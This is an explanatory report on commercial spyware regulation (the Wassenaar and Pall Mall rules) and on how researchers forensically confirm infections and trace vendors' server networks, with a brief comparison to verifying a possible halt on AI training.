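# Independent investigations and leaks as a check on spyware rules, and what they could reveal about an AI training halt

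## What the spyware rules require and why nobody inspects compliance

Commercial spyware is software that companies sell to governments to secretly take data from a phone or computer, or to take control of it. States have had international rules on this trade since 2013, and some of them agreed further guidelines in November 2026. No international body checks whether anyone follows the rules, and there are no spyware inspectors or register of sales. Most of what the public knows about sellers, buyers and targets comes from people without official powers: university laboratories, NGOs, journalists, technology companies' security teams, and occasionally someone who leaks a vendor's files.

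*Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, links the demand for spyware to encryption. Police and intelligence agencies used to get a customer's communications by asking the telephone company. Once messaging services adopted end-to-end encryption, governments argued that this no longer worked. Spyware avoids the problem by running on the device itself, where the messages are readable. It enters through an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in the device's software. Its operator can then read stored messages, record calls, switch on the microphone or track the owner's movements.

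Many larger states can build some of these tools themselves, but most states depend entirely on private suppliers. Bromley and Maletta found 43 companies in 18 states that make spyware, 25 of them in India, Israel and Italy. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports a UK intelligence estimate that about 100 countries have acquired commercial intrusion tools, a category wider than spyware.

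The best known outside investigator is the Citizen Lab, a research laboratory at the University of Toronto. Amnesty International's Security Lab does similar forensic work, and Access Now, a digital rights NGO, helps activists and journalists who suspect an infection. Forbidden Stories, a journalists' network in Paris, coordinated the 2021 Pegasus Project, an investigation into the use of Pegasus, phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. These civil-society investigators can examine a phone if its owner hands it over, but they cannot order a vendor to show its records or a ministry to produce a licence.

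### Export controls under the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement, established in 1996, is a group of 42 states that control exports of items on shared lists of weapons and "dual-use" goods (civilian items with military applications). Its members include the United States, India, Russia and nearly all EU countries. Any member can propose a change to the lists, but every member must agree to it. After the Arab Spring of 2011, reports emerged that Western firms, including Italy's Hacking Team, had supplied surveillance tools to governments accused of serious human rights violations. *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* (Korzak, 2025) describes the campaign for international regulation that followed. In 2013, the members added a first set of spyware technologies to the dual-use list.

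Entry 4.A.5 covers systems for the "generation, command and control, or delivery" of intrusion software. The list defines intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures, in order to extract or modify data and in some cases to take control of the device. The entry therefore controls the system an operator uses to build, send and steer that software, rather than the code that ends up on the target's phone.

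That wording caused trouble at once because people who defend computer networks also use systems that fit it. A penetration tester, for example, breaks into a client's network to find its weak points. In 2015, the US Department of Commerce proposed rules to apply the new entry, but industry and security researchers objected so strongly that the government dropped the proposal that year and went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. The changes of 2016 and 2017 exempted vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw so that somebody can fix it, and the response to cyber incidents. The 2017 notes did not explicitly exempt penetration testing tools or exploits, and Bromley and Maletta see signs that some governments use the entry to license advanced versions of both. The United States added the amended control to its regulations only in 2021, eight years after the original decision.

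A listing has no effect until each member writes it into national law. A company that wants to export a listed system then applies to its own government for a licence. Under the Wassenaar guidelines, the application should describe the item and its performance, and name the purchaser, end-user and end-use. The government decides alone, because the guidelines leave licensing "under national control". Members tell one another when they refuse a dual-use licence for an export to a non-member, but they have no duty to tell the public anything.

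The UK and Switzerland publish figures detailed enough for a reader to identify licences for spyware and related tools, and journalists have obtained more through freedom of information requests. The EU publishes totals, which for the intrusion software entry ranged from 7 to 25 licences a year between 2015 and 2021, with 20 applications in 2022. In 2017, when the EU also broke down refusals by item, it reported 16 licences and 13 denials, so refusal was a real possibility at least in that year. The figures are otherwise hard to interpret, because only 14 member states supplied data on surveillance exports for 2022 and an unknown share of the licences may be for penetration testing tools that were never used on dissidents' phones.

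The controls formally cover most of the industry, but that coverage doesn't show how strictly any particular government licenses exports. Korzak stresses that Israel and China are both outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. Bromley and Maletta count at least 22 non-members that apply the dual-use list through their own laws. Together with the members, that makes at least 64 states, home to 95 per cent of the 188 makers of surveillance tools in their survey. (The missing 5 per cent matches the ten Chinese companies they found.) That figure counts Israel as covered. Israel generally adopts the list, but Korzak notes that its controls on intrusion software are less stringent than what Wassenaar members agreed in 2013, and 11 of the 43 spyware makers are Israeli. Companies can also move. FinFisher, the maker of FinSpy, reportedly shifted its work in this area to offices in non-member states once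 the controls came in.

The larger limitation is that the Arrangement covers only transfers across borders, not the development, possession or use of spyware. A government that uses a legally imported system against its own opposition breaks no Wassenaar rule. Within the EU, even the import may not be controlled, because the EU's dual-use regulation does not require a licence to move these tools between member states. Korzak points out that several EU governments had reportedly used NSO Group's products without triggering any export control procedure. States have also not settled whether a cloud service counts as an export if the software stays on the vendor's servers and the customer only logs in.

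### The Pall Mall codes

The Pall Mall Process, a diplomatic initiative that France and the UK launched in London in February 2024, tries to address the purchase and use of spyware as well as its export. It covers "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", including spyware, hackers for hire, and the trade in software flaws and exploits. Its first substantial product was a code of practice for governments, agreed in Paris in April 2025.

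The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) is described in its opening paragraph as "voluntary and non-binding". The supporting states commit to weighing the risk of internal repression and human rights abuse when they license exports, and to licensing only for a specific end-user and a defined lawful purpose. They also commit to setting up independent oversight of their own use and offering victims some route to redress. Much of this is qualified by phrases such as "where applicable" and "as appropriate", and many of the listed practices, including reporting on oversight, begin with "exploring opportunities". At the end, the states say they intend to review progress regularly, but they don't name anyone to do it.

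Twenty-five states supported the code at first, and 27 had signed by July 2026. Israel and India, two of the three countries with the most spyware makers, were not taking part. The signatories include Ghana, Greece, Hungary, Italy and Poland, all of which have a record of government spyware abuse, according to *Tackling the Proliferation of Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* (Paulus 2025). Their signatures may show that the code reaches the governments that matter, or only that signing is easy. There is some support for the second reading, because the code has no mechanism for holding a state accountable if it ignores its commitments. In June 2025 Paulus, a researcher at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, proposed that academics and NGOs record violations and implementation and that governments write national reports, with a secretariat possibly collecting the results.

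Seventeen months later, nothing of the kind was in place. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, said that countries were taking steps at home but that there was no clear way to track them and no real feedback or reporting mechanism (Starks, 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*). France and the UK do hold quarterly workshops for the signatories and have said they intend to monitor progress.

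Governments adopted a companion document for companies on schedule, on 11 November 2026, at the third Pall Mall conference. According to Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, 14 of the 43 countries at the meeting endorsed it, including the UK, France, the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan. Under these guidelines, a company should vet its customers, build in technical safeguards, keep a system for monitoring and reporting abuse, and stop sales and support where serious misuse is a credible risk. Vendors are therefore left to monitor their own clients. The guidelines are also non-binding, and a company that disregards them faces no penalty. Any pressure would have to come from governments as customers and licensing authorities. Access Now had argued for stronger measures, including a mandatory "kill switch" that would let a vendor disable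 its product in the hands of an abusive customer, but did not get them.

### What verification would take

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether the parties to an agreement are keeping to it. In arms control it usually has four parts. The parties declare what they hold or do. Inspectors visit the declared sites to check the declarations. Somebody also searches for undeclared activity. An authorised body then weighs the evidence and judges whether a party is in breach. The Chemical Weapons Convention has all four. Its members declare their weapons and relevant chemical plants to an organisation in The Hague, whose inspectors visit the declared sites. A member that suspects a hidden site can request a short-notice "challenge inspection", and the organisation's governing bodies consider the results.

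The spyware rules contain a fragment of the first part, because a licence application works as a declaration of sorts. It records what a company wants to sell, to whom and for what purpose, but it goes to the company's own government and generally stays there. Wassenaar members share their refusals. EU members also share approvals, and their officials exchange information in an expert group on surveillance technology. A ministry can therefore learn that a neighbouring government has refused a sale to a particular customer, and a prosecutor who suspects an illegal export can check the shipment against the application. But the buyer declares nothing under either set of rules, and a sale within one country produces no export record.

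Export law also lets a state attach conditions on who may use an item after delivery and how they may use it. In principle, the exporting state can send officials to check compliance, but such visits are uncommon even for conventional arms, which an inspector can at least count. With spyware, the inspector would have to look through the list of targets on a foreign agency's console, and few agencies seem likely to agree to that.

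No international body inspects vendors or their customers. The nearest thing so far has been a parliamentary inquiry. After journalists published the findings of the Pegasus Project, the European Parliament set up a committee, known as PEGA, to investigate Pegasus and similar spyware. In 2023 the committee concluded that several EU and non-EU governments had used Pegasus in violation of EU law.

No official body is responsible for searching for undeclared activity either. The states supporting the Pall Mall code nearly admit this when they encourage civil society, academia and industry to continue their research into intrusion tools, and undertake to look for ways of protecting independent researchers from intimidatory lawsuits. There is also no international body that judges compliance. In theory the code's signatories could call one another out, but Paulus considers this extremely unlikely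 among such like-minded states and expects civil society organisations to do the naming and shaming.

Anything stronger faces several obstacles. One is secrecy, since the customers are police forces, intelligence services and militaries. Paulus told Panagiotopoulos that governments with modest intelligence budgets regard the tools they buy as important to national security and will probably not submit to an accountability mechanism voluntarily. Another is that vendors can send software abroad over the internet without going through customs, and the licensing authorities of smaller states may lack the forensic skills to notice. A third is that the Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus and Russia is a member, so agreement on new controls has become harder since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

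The hardest obstacle to overcome is probably that the rules allow governments to have spyware. Possessing a chemical weapon is itself a breach, so an inspector who finds one has found a violation. But an interior ministry found running Pegasus may well be entitled to own it. To establish a breach, the inspector would have to know whom the ministry targeted and why, and then judge those choices against a standard. The Pall Mall standard is "responsible" use, and Paulus observes that it remains unclear whether a practice is irresponsible when domestic law allows it but international human rights law does not.

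### Three kinds of violation

Journalists and campaigners often use "violation" for acts that differ a good deal in law and in the evidence needed to prove them.

An unlicensed export is the simplest violation in concept. A company ships a controlled item without the licence its own country's law requires. To prove it, an investigator has to know about both the transfer and the paperwork, and outsiders seldom have the paperwork. In 2019 Novalpina Capital, the investment firm that had bought into NSO Group, claimed that Bulgaria and Cyprus had licensed NSO's exports, and both governments denied it. Without a public register, outsiders had no easy way to find out who was right. Exporting without a licence may also be legal. The list entries contain technical thresholds, and companies have reportedly supplied phone-extraction tools that fell below them and so needed no licence.

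Whether an export breaches a sanction or embargo depends on who receives it. Since 2011 the EU has restricted exports to Iran and Syria of equipment and software for monitoring internet or telephone communications, and it later added Myanmar, Venezuela, Belarus and Russia. The Iran ban covers equipment intended for the regime's use in monitoring communications, while the Myanmar ban covers items that are or may be intended for the military or the Border Guard Police. The United States has also sanctioned some spyware vendors, so doing business with the seller can itself be a breach.

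A government can abuse spyware by targeting a journalist, a lawyer or a political opponent even when every export was properly licensed. In 2022, for instance, the Greek government acknowledged that it had licensed Intellexa, a spyware vendor, to export its Predator spyware to Madagascar. Bromley and Maletta mention this among the cases in which critics have attacked EU governments for approving sales to countries with poor human rights records. Human rights law may well forbid how the customer uses the spyware, and Chatham House (2024), the London policy institute, finds that states frequently use intrusion tools in ways that violate it. But in such cases it is the customer who breaks the law, and the exporter may have obeyed every export rule that applied.

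Some export rules require governments to consider how a buyer might use surveillance tools. Since 2015, Switzerland has refused export permits where there is reason to believe that the recipient will use surveillance goods for repression. In April 2025 the EU amended its criteria for arms exports, which member states must also take into account for surveillance tools going to armies and security forces. A clear risk that an item would "facilitate" internal repression is now a ground for refusal. Previously, the risk had to be that someone would use the item to commit repression. Under both rules, officials assess the risk when they decide on a licence, but neither rule assigns anyone to check later how the customer used the tool.

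No official tally exists, but most of the cases investigators have exposed involve abusive use rather than illegal exports, because the evidence comes from victims' phones. A victim can hand an infected phone to a laboratory, and traces on it can show that somebody used a particular product against that person. The phone does not show whether the vendor had an export licence. A long list of exposed abuses is therefore poor evidence of widespread illegal exporting, and a shortage of proven illegal exports is equally poor evidence that companies are obeying the licensing laws.

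### A halt on AI training

An international halt on training advanced AI systems would be a different kind of rule, but it would also raise the question of who checks compliance. A training run is the process that produces an AI model. Large numbers of specialised chips process a huge body of data, often for weeks or months, and adjust the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to improve its predictions. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. For the most common kind of language model, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data would therefore need about 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

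A training halt is an agreement to stop training AI systems above a stated size or capability, such as a fixed number of FLOP. As of December 2026, no international halt is in force. If one were, any training run above the limit would be a breach whatever its purpose, so an investigator would not need to sort responsible from irresponsible use. But the investigator would lack the starting point that an infected phone gives in spyware cases.

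## How researchers establish that a phone was infected

Vendors design spyware so that the phone's owner won't notice it, so something else has to prompt an investigation. In August 2026, Apple prompted one by warning people in 110 countries that somebody had probably attacked their iPhones with commercial spyware, as Vicens (2026) reported in *More than a dozen Serbians targeted with mercenary spyware*. Apple doesn't disclose what triggers these threat notifications. One recipient was a student in Serbia's protest movement, whose phone had the first Pegasus infection of 2026 that Citizen Lab confirmed.

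### One phone, step by step

The student was one of twelve people who took such a warning to the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights NGO. SHARE worked with Citizen Lab, which analysed files from the iPhone with the student's consent. Consent matters because a phone can hold years of private messages, including other people's. Analysts can usually work from a backup that the owner makes on a computer, along with diagnostic logs, which record the phone's crashes and running programs.

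The analysts then search this material for indicators of compromise. An indicator may be a file, a web domain or the name of a process (a running program) that researchers have linked to particular spyware. John Scott-Railton, a senior researcher at Citizen Lab, said in European Western Balkans' *Surveillance scandal in Serbia* (2026) that the team looked for both general signs of hacking and indicators tied to specific products.

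Traces mean little until somebody puts them in order. Citizen Lab withheld the exact dates in the student's case for privacy, but a full timeline for another victim, the Moroccan journalist Omar Radi, appears in Amnesty International's *Forensic Methodology Report* (2021). These entries come from his iPhone on 11 February 2019:

| Time (UTC) | Trace | Amnesty's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 14:45:45 | Browser data from an unfamiliar web address | The phone has contacted a server that installs Pegasus |
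| 14:45:53 | The icon of a page at the same address | The page has loaded |
| 14:45:54 | A new settings file | Something has probably stopped the phone from sending crash reports to Apple |
| 14:45:56 | A process called "bh" | The attack takes full control of the phone and prepares it for the main spyware |
| 14:46:23 | A process called "roleaboutd" | A later stage of Pegasus is running |

Most of these entries are weak evidence on their own. A browser can end up at a strange address by accident, and phones run hundreds of processes with obscure names. An innocent explanation is much harder to find when an unknown program starts eleven seconds after the phone contacts a suspect server and two seconds after a change that probably disabled crash reporting.

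A timeline like this shows that the phone was broken into, but analysts still have to identify the spyware. Amnesty found references to "bh" in a copy of Pegasus that researchers had captured in 2016. In the student's case, Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) reported "high-confidence indicators" of Pegasus from December 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that the spyware had come in through a zero-click attack on Apple's iMessage, which didn't require the student to open or tap anything, and added that there might have been other infections. Neither laboratory attaches a percentage to "high confidence". In practice, it depends on how distinctive the traces are and whether analysts have ever seen them on a phone without the spyware.

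### The cases that built the method

The 2016 copy of Pegasus came from a failed attack. On 10 and 11 August that year, Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights defender in the United Arab Emirates, received text messages promising "new secrets" about torture in the country's prisons, each with a link. Mansoor, whom attackers had already targeted with FinFisher's spyware in 2011 and Hacking Team's in 2012, forwarded the messages to Citizen Lab without tapping the links.

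In *The Million Dollar Dissident*, Marczak and Scott-Railton (2016) report that they recognised the domain because they had already mapped a network of 237 servers and connected it to NSO Group. They opened the link on a factory-reset iPhone running the same version of Apple's software as Mansoor's, and watched an unknown program install itself. The attack chained three zero-days, flaws that the manufacturer doesn't yet know about. Several hundred pieces of text in the captured files contained the word "Pegasus". The researchers therefore had a copy of the spyware itself, which most later investigations have not obtained, although they had no infected phone from a victim.

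That approach needs a target who notices a message and keeps it. It still works occasionally, as in February 2025, when two Serbian journalists received suspicious links on the messaging app Viber. Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) matched the links' domain to Pegasus with high confidence. But Amnesty has traced zero-click attacks, which give the target nothing to forward, back to May 2018. Investigators had to learn to detect infections from the traces left on the phone.

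Amnesty published its method for detecting infections in July 2021, alongside the Pegasus Project, whose journalists were working from a leaked list of phone numbers. Its analysts had noticed the same odd process names on phones in several countries. Many closely resembled the names of Apple's own processes. For instance, "fmld" resembles Apple's "fmfd", and Amnesty checked that recent versions of the iPhone's software contained no legitimate program called "fmld". Pegasus had also begun deleting its process names from the iPhone's table of processes that had used the network, but it left the matching entries in a second table, which records how much data each process used. Amnesty found these leftover entries on none of the clean iPhones it analysed, so it could treat them as another indicator of infection.

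Amnesty released the Mobile Verification Toolkit along with its method. The toolkit is free software that checks a phone's data against lists of known indicators. Rappler, a news site in the Philippines, reported that it handles both iPhones and Android phones. Other people can use the published method to repeat the work, but the vendor can also use it to learn what to change. NSO shut down many of its servers in 2018, shortly after Amnesty and Citizen Lab published reports about them.

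In September 2021 Citizen Lab found another live exploit in a backup of a Saudi activist's iPhone. Its analysts had examined the phone in March, found Pegasus and kept the data. When they went through the backup again, they noticed 31 files with the ending ".gif", which normally means a simple image or animation. *FORCEDENTRY* (Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues, 2021) reports that 27 were copies of one tiny Photoshop file and the other four were PDFs. All had arrived immediately before the infection, and their format matched two types of crash that the team had seen on another phone as Pegasus attacked it. Citizen Lab sent the files to Apple on 7 September. Six days later, Apple confirmed that they exploited a previously unknown flaw and released a fix.

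The team blamed NSO for two reasons. The phone had the same orphaned entries that Amnesty had described, and one of the spyware's processes was named "setframed". Citizen Lab had seen that name in a Pegasus attack on an Al Jazeera journalist in July 2020 but had never published it, which makes the match more convincing because an impostor trying to frame NSO could not have copied the name from a report.

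The cases involving Paragon Solutions, the Israeli vendor of Graphite spyware, began with a tip about one domain rather than with a victim. According to Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025), the tip led researchers to a network of servers, and they passed the details to Meta, WhatsApp's parent company. WhatsApp then found and blocked a zero-click attack. On 31 January 2025, it warned roughly 90 account holders that it believed Paragon's spyware had targeted them.

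Three of those people, all in Italy, gave Citizen Lab their Android phones to examine. The analysts looked for a trace they call BIGPRETZEL, which they believe is unique to Graphite. They found it on the phones of Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, who founded an organisation that rescues migrants at sea, but not on the phone of Francesco Cancellato, editor of the news site Fanpage.it.

In April 2025 Apple sent out its own warnings, and two journalists who received them went to Citizen Lab. Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught*, published that June, reports that one journalist's phone had repeatedly contacted a server in the Paragon network that the lab had mapped. On the phone of the other journalist, Cancellato's colleague Ciro Pellegrino, the analysts found only the iMessage account that the attacker had used against the first journalist. They therefore described the first phone as compromised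 and Pellegrino's as targeted.

### Being targeted and being infected

Citizen Lab now defines "targeted" to mean that an operator selected the person for infection, and "infected" to mean that an examination of the device confirmed that the attack succeeded. A phone can show traces of an attack without evidence of infection, even if it was infected later. On a Rwandan activist's iPhone, Amnesty found traces of an attack on 17 May 2021 but no evidence that it had succeeded, followed by successful infections on 18 and 23 June.

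A threat notification can be very good evidence that someone targeted a phone, but the attack may still have failed. In 2023 Apple warned two members of Serbian civil society, and several organisations examined their phones. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported that somebody had tried to hack both phones but failed because the owners had installed the latest software. Notifications also differ in how much information they give. WhatsApp named Paragon in its 2025 warnings, whereas Apple referred only to advanced spyware, without specifying which.

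The Serbian figures from 2026 are easy to misread for this reason. In September SHARE announced that 14 people had been targets since the start of the year, and Vicens described a "wave of spyware infections". SHARE Foundation's *Students and Opposition Politicians Targeted by Spyware* (2026) breaks the figures down. Twelve people had received Apple's warning, but the laboratories had confirmed an infection for only one of them, the student. SHARE's own analysts had also found two phones infected with a new version of NoviSpy, a different Android spyware. That makes three confirmed infections and eleven people with a warning alone. Citizen Lab advises anyone who gets a warning to presume that their phone is infected. That is sensible for the owner, but anyone counting infections should count those eleven separately.

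The same confusion returned in October, six days before Serbia's parliamentary election. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reports with high confidence that the phone of Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade, had been hacked with Pegasus that year. It also says that Rade Bajić, a prosecutor who had worked on a corruption case against senior officials, had received a notification from Apple. *Two more Serbian opposition figures targeted with spyware, researchers say* (Smalley, 2026) reports that his phone was still being analysed. Yet *Citizen Lab* (2026), a BBC Serbian story republished by the Bosnian newspaper Oslobođenje, said that analysts had found traces of spyware on both men's phones. Bajić had received two warnings, dated 13 and 27 August, but no forensic analysis had confirmed an infection. Serbia's security agency had already dismissed the September announcements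 as "trivial sensationalism", and overstatements like this make such a dismissal easier to defend.

### Identifying the product and identifying the government

Analysts can usually name the spyware with more confidence than the government behind it. A vendor sells much the same code to all its customers, so a trace from a Moroccan phone can help to identify an infection in Hungary, and analysts can use each new case to check their earlier findings. Evidence about the customer doesn't build up this way. Operators hide behind rented servers and throwaway accounts. Scott-Railton pointed out that, by NSO's account, Pegasus logs every use on the customer's premises. Those logs would be the most reliable evidence of who ordered an attack, but an investigator would need the customer's cooperation to read them.

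Evidence on phones can sometimes show that two attacks came from the same customer. Citizen Lab argues that vendors normally give each customer its own infrastructure, so the iMessage account on both journalists' phones probably belonged to one Paragon client. Amnesty found the same pair of iMessage accounts on the phones of two Hungarian journalists. Such matches group victims by customer, but identifying the customer takes other evidence. In August 2021, for example, Citizen Lab identified nine Bahraini activists whose iPhones had been infected with Pegasus. According to Vumetric's *Pegasus Spyware Uses iPhone Zero-Click iMessage Zero-Day* (2021), Citizen Lab could tie at least four of them to an operator that it linked with high confidence to Bahrain's government.

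Without that sort of link, the argument rests on motive and means. In Mansoor's case, Marczak and Scott-Railton reasoned that the attack was expensive, that NSO sold only to governments, and that the UAE had targeted him before, and they called these "indicators" that the UAE was the likely operator. Bajić argued similarly in 2026 that companies that deal in Pegasus work only with governments, and that he has only one government. His suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a foreign customer. Starks (2026) observes in *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* that investigators rarely establish who used Pegasus in a given case.

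NoviSpy is an exception because installing it requires physical access to the phone. Police had held one of the two students' phones during questioning. The version researchers found in 2024 sent its data to an internet address belonging to Serbia's security agency. Such evidence implicates an institution much more directly than a Pegasus infection does, and it exists only because the attackers used a cruder tool.

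### Independent confirmation

Most readers can't check these findings themselves, so it matters whether someone else has. Before the Pegasus Project began publishing, Forbidden Stories and Amnesty asked Citizen Lab to review the forensic work. They supplied phone backups and a description of the method, but no information about the phones' owners. In its *Independent Peer Review of Amnesty International’s Forensic Methods for Identifying Pegasus Spyware* (2021), Citizen Lab confirmed infections in four of the backups. Before the review, it had compiled its own list of Pegasus process names, which included 28 of the 45 names on Amnesty's list. It had never seen any of the 45 in connection with a legitimate app.

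This is good evidence that Amnesty wasn't inventing patterns, but the two laboratories are not completely independent. They had exchanged lists of suspect domains in 2020, and they find new process names in the same way, by looking for programs that start just after a phone contacts a known Pegasus server or alongside other known Pegasus processes. If an early identification of a server or process were wrong, both laboratories could repeat the mistake. The review also doesn't give a false positive rate, which is how often analysts declare a clean phone infected.

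Apple and WhatsApp are better placed to catch such an error, because they know their own software and can see parts of an attack that the phone's owner can't. Apple confirmed and repaired the flaws in the Mansoor and FORCEDENTRY cases. Citizen Lab's *BLASTPASS* (2023) describes a working Pegasus exploit found on the phone of an employee of a Washington organisation, and Apple confirmed and repaired those flaws too. A patch proves that the exploit was real, but not who made it. WhatsApp went further in the Paragon investigation and said publicly that it also associated BIGPRETZEL with Paragon.

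The most direct test came in June 2025, when the parliamentary committee that oversees Italy's intelligence services reported that the government had used Graphite against Casarini and Caccia. Citizen Lab had found a trace of the spyware on both men's phones three months earlier. The committee could not determine who had targeted Cancellato. Two phones are a small sample, but laboratories can very rarely compare their results with a government's own account.

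The published record still contains small errors. In March 2025 Citizen Lab listed seven dates on which Graphite was present on Caccia's phone and one for Casarini's. The table in *Graphite Caught* lists one for Caccia and seven for Casarini. The discrepancy doesn't affect the finding that both phones were infected, but outsiders can't tell which version is right without the logs.

### The dispute over the Catalan cases

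The best-known challenge to these methods also involved access to the logs. In April 2022 Citizen Lab published *CatalanGate*, a report that identified at least 65 people connected with the Catalan independence movement as targets of spyware. Of these, 63 were targeted with Pegasus, and the researchers found that at least 51 people's phones had been infected. They did not conclusively name an operator, but they thought strong circumstantial evidence pointed to the Spanish authorities.

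José Javier Olivas Osuna, a political scientist at Spain's distance-learning university, UNED, was among the most persistent critics. Critics objected to the sampling because Citizen Lab had found participants largely through pro-independence networks, and one of the report's authors had ties to those circles. They also said that Citizen Lab had not released its data, so nobody else could repeat the analysis, and that it had not properly addressed the possibility of false positives.

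Citizen Lab stood by its findings. It had not presented the 65 as a random sample. Amnesty's Security Lab had also independently found evidence of Pegasus in material that Citizen Lab gave it from some of the phones. Citizen Lab keeps the raw data private because the files contain participants' personal information and full disclosure would help vendors remove the traces their spyware leaves.

The sampling complaint seems to me to matter less than the critics suggest, at least for the forensic findings. A skewed sample can't show how common spyware was in Catalonia, or whether opponents of independence were also targets, but it has no bearing on whether Pegasus was on a particular phone. The complaint about disclosure is stronger. Withholding indicators is useful, as it was with "setframed" in the FORCEDENTRY case, but it means outsiders have to trust two laboratories with similar methods.

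According to press accounts, Paz Esteban, then head of Spain's intelligence agency, the CNI, told a closed parliamentary committee in May 2022 that the agency had spied on 18 people in the Catalan independence movement with a judge's approval. They included Pere Aragonès, the Catalan president at the time. Her testimony confirmed that the state had spied on the movement, but it left most of the 65 cases without an acknowledged operator.

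### Why a clean result proves little

Finding no trace of spyware is nearly always weak evidence that a phone wasn't infected, although finding a trace can be strong evidence of infection. WhatsApp had told Cancellato that he was a target, for example, but his phone contained no sign of BIGPRETZEL. Citizen Lab warned that the phone could still have been infected, because Android's logs are sporadic. The phone may never have recorded the relevant event, or may have since overwritten the record.

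iPhones lose evidence too. Amnesty found that Safari's browsing history usually disappears within a few months, and that Pegasus sometimes deletes traces itself. By 2021 Pegasus also seemed to have stopped installing itself permanently on iPhones. Restarting the phone then removes the program, and an analyst who wants a copy has to extract it from memory before that happens. Some useful files are missing from an ordinary backup, and to reach them Amnesty had to jailbreak the phone, which means removing Apple's restrictions on it. That wasn't possible on every device.

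An examination can also find only the indicators that someone has learned to recognise, and a new spyware product or version may leave different traces. Citizen Lab had the FORCEDENTRY files in a backup for months before its analysts understood what they were. This is a good reason to keep the data from a phone that looks clean, since re-examining it later may reveal an infection.

These problems are worse on Android. An ordinary iPhone backup includes a database of processes that have used the network, and its entries can last a long time. When Amnesty examined the Moroccan activist Maati Monjib's iPhone in 2019, it still held a record of a process called "bh" from April 2018. Android phones generally keep less of this history, and new log entries soon replace old ones, so Amnesty built its method mainly around iPhones. Because infections are easier to confirm on iPhones, a list of confirmed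 victims will contain too many iPhone users. In the Catalan report, Citizen Lab said it had probably undercounted the victims heavily, since most people in Spain use Android.

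## How researchers trace sellers and government customers

Spyware has to send the data it collects to its operator, usually through a server on the public internet. Researchers can contact the same server, so they can study a vendor's network without a victim's phone and sometimes use it to find victims.

Few customers let infected phones connect directly to their own offices, because anyone who noticed the traffic could see where it went. Citizen Lab's *Hide and Seek* (2018) reports that a phone infected with Pegasus contacts a front-end server, which NSO Group or its customer rents from a cloud company. That server appears to forward the data through a chain of others to a machine on the customer's premises. Front-end servers use HTTPS, the encryption used by secure websites, so each one needs a domain name and a certificate, a file that identifies the server and that anyone who connects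 to it can read.

### From one server to a network

Researchers start with a server they already associate with a vendor, for example because a captured copy of the spyware contacts it. They then look for a fingerprint, a feature that the vendor's other servers are likely to share. In 2016, unexpected visitors to a Pegasus server saw a decoy page that looked like part of a normal website. The decoy's code was part of the spyware's server software and probably existed nowhere else, so any other server that returned the same page was probably part of the Pegasus network too.

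To find those other servers, researchers search records of internet-wide scans. Companies such as Censys regularly contact every address in IPv4, the older system of internet addresses, and store the certificates and responses they receive. The records go back years, so a search can also find servers that a vendor has since switched off.

Vendors can make a fingerprint useless by changing their software. After Citizen Lab's August 2016 report on the attack on Ahmed Mansoor, NSO removed the decoy pages and set its servers to close the connection unless the visitor had a valid link. Citizen Lab kept track of the network partly because one operator accidentally reused some of its old servers, which helped the researchers build a new fingerprint. They have not published it because other people could use it to list NSO's domains and cause harm, so outsiders can't check how many unrelated servers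 would match.

### Hacking Team's suspected customers

Hacking Team advertised its spyware, Remote Control System, as "untraceable" to any particular government. Citizen Lab tested the claim in *Mapping Hacking Team’s “Untraceable” Spyware* (2014). The researchers began with servers listed in files that antivirus programs had flagged on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files. They devised six fingerprints from these servers and searched public collections of scan data for matches.

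The researchers had to avoid relying on features that unrelated servers might share. For instance, many of Hacking Team's servers answered a faulty request with an error message containing a distinctive typo. But the typo came from an open-source program that a Hacking Team employee had written and anybody could use, so Citizen Lab didn't treat it as sufficient to identify a server as Hacking Team's.

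The matches included groups of servers that shared identical certificates but were in different countries. The researchers suspected that each group was a chain carrying data to a single government. To test this, they used the fact that older operating systems number all the packets of data they send in one sequence. If a researcher contacts such a server twice and there is a gap between the numbers on its replies, the server has sent something to somebody else in between.

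One group had servers in Hong Kong, the Netherlands, the UK and the United States. The researchers waited until a fifth server, in Mexico, was idle and noted its packet number. They sent a request to one of the four and checked the Mexican server again. The number had jumped, so the Mexican server must have handled the request as well. They repeated the test more than ten times. The Mexican server could still have been passing the data on. But it showed no sign of contacting another machine, and it responded as quickly as unrelated machines at neighbouring addresses, so the researchers concluded that the chain ended there.

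Citizen Lab named 21 governments as suspected current or former users of the spyware. Its published list of endpoints, the servers where chains ended, covers 18 of the 21 countries. For Oman, Panama and the United Arab Emirates, it relied on other clues, such as a bait document about Omani poetry and a server that an attacker had used against Mansoor and that was registered to Royal Group, an Emirati company.

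Sudan was on the list because of one endpoint, seen in scans from December 2012 to January 2014. It belonged to a block of eight addresses called "Mesbar", an Arabic word for a probing device. The name is suggestive, but neither it nor the address identifies an agency. A Saudi endpoint's address was registered to a shipping company. The method could also miss customers, because the packet test works only on an idle server that uses the older numbering system. Files stolen from Hacking Team in 2015 let researchers check the map against the company's records.

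### Pegasus infections in 45 countries

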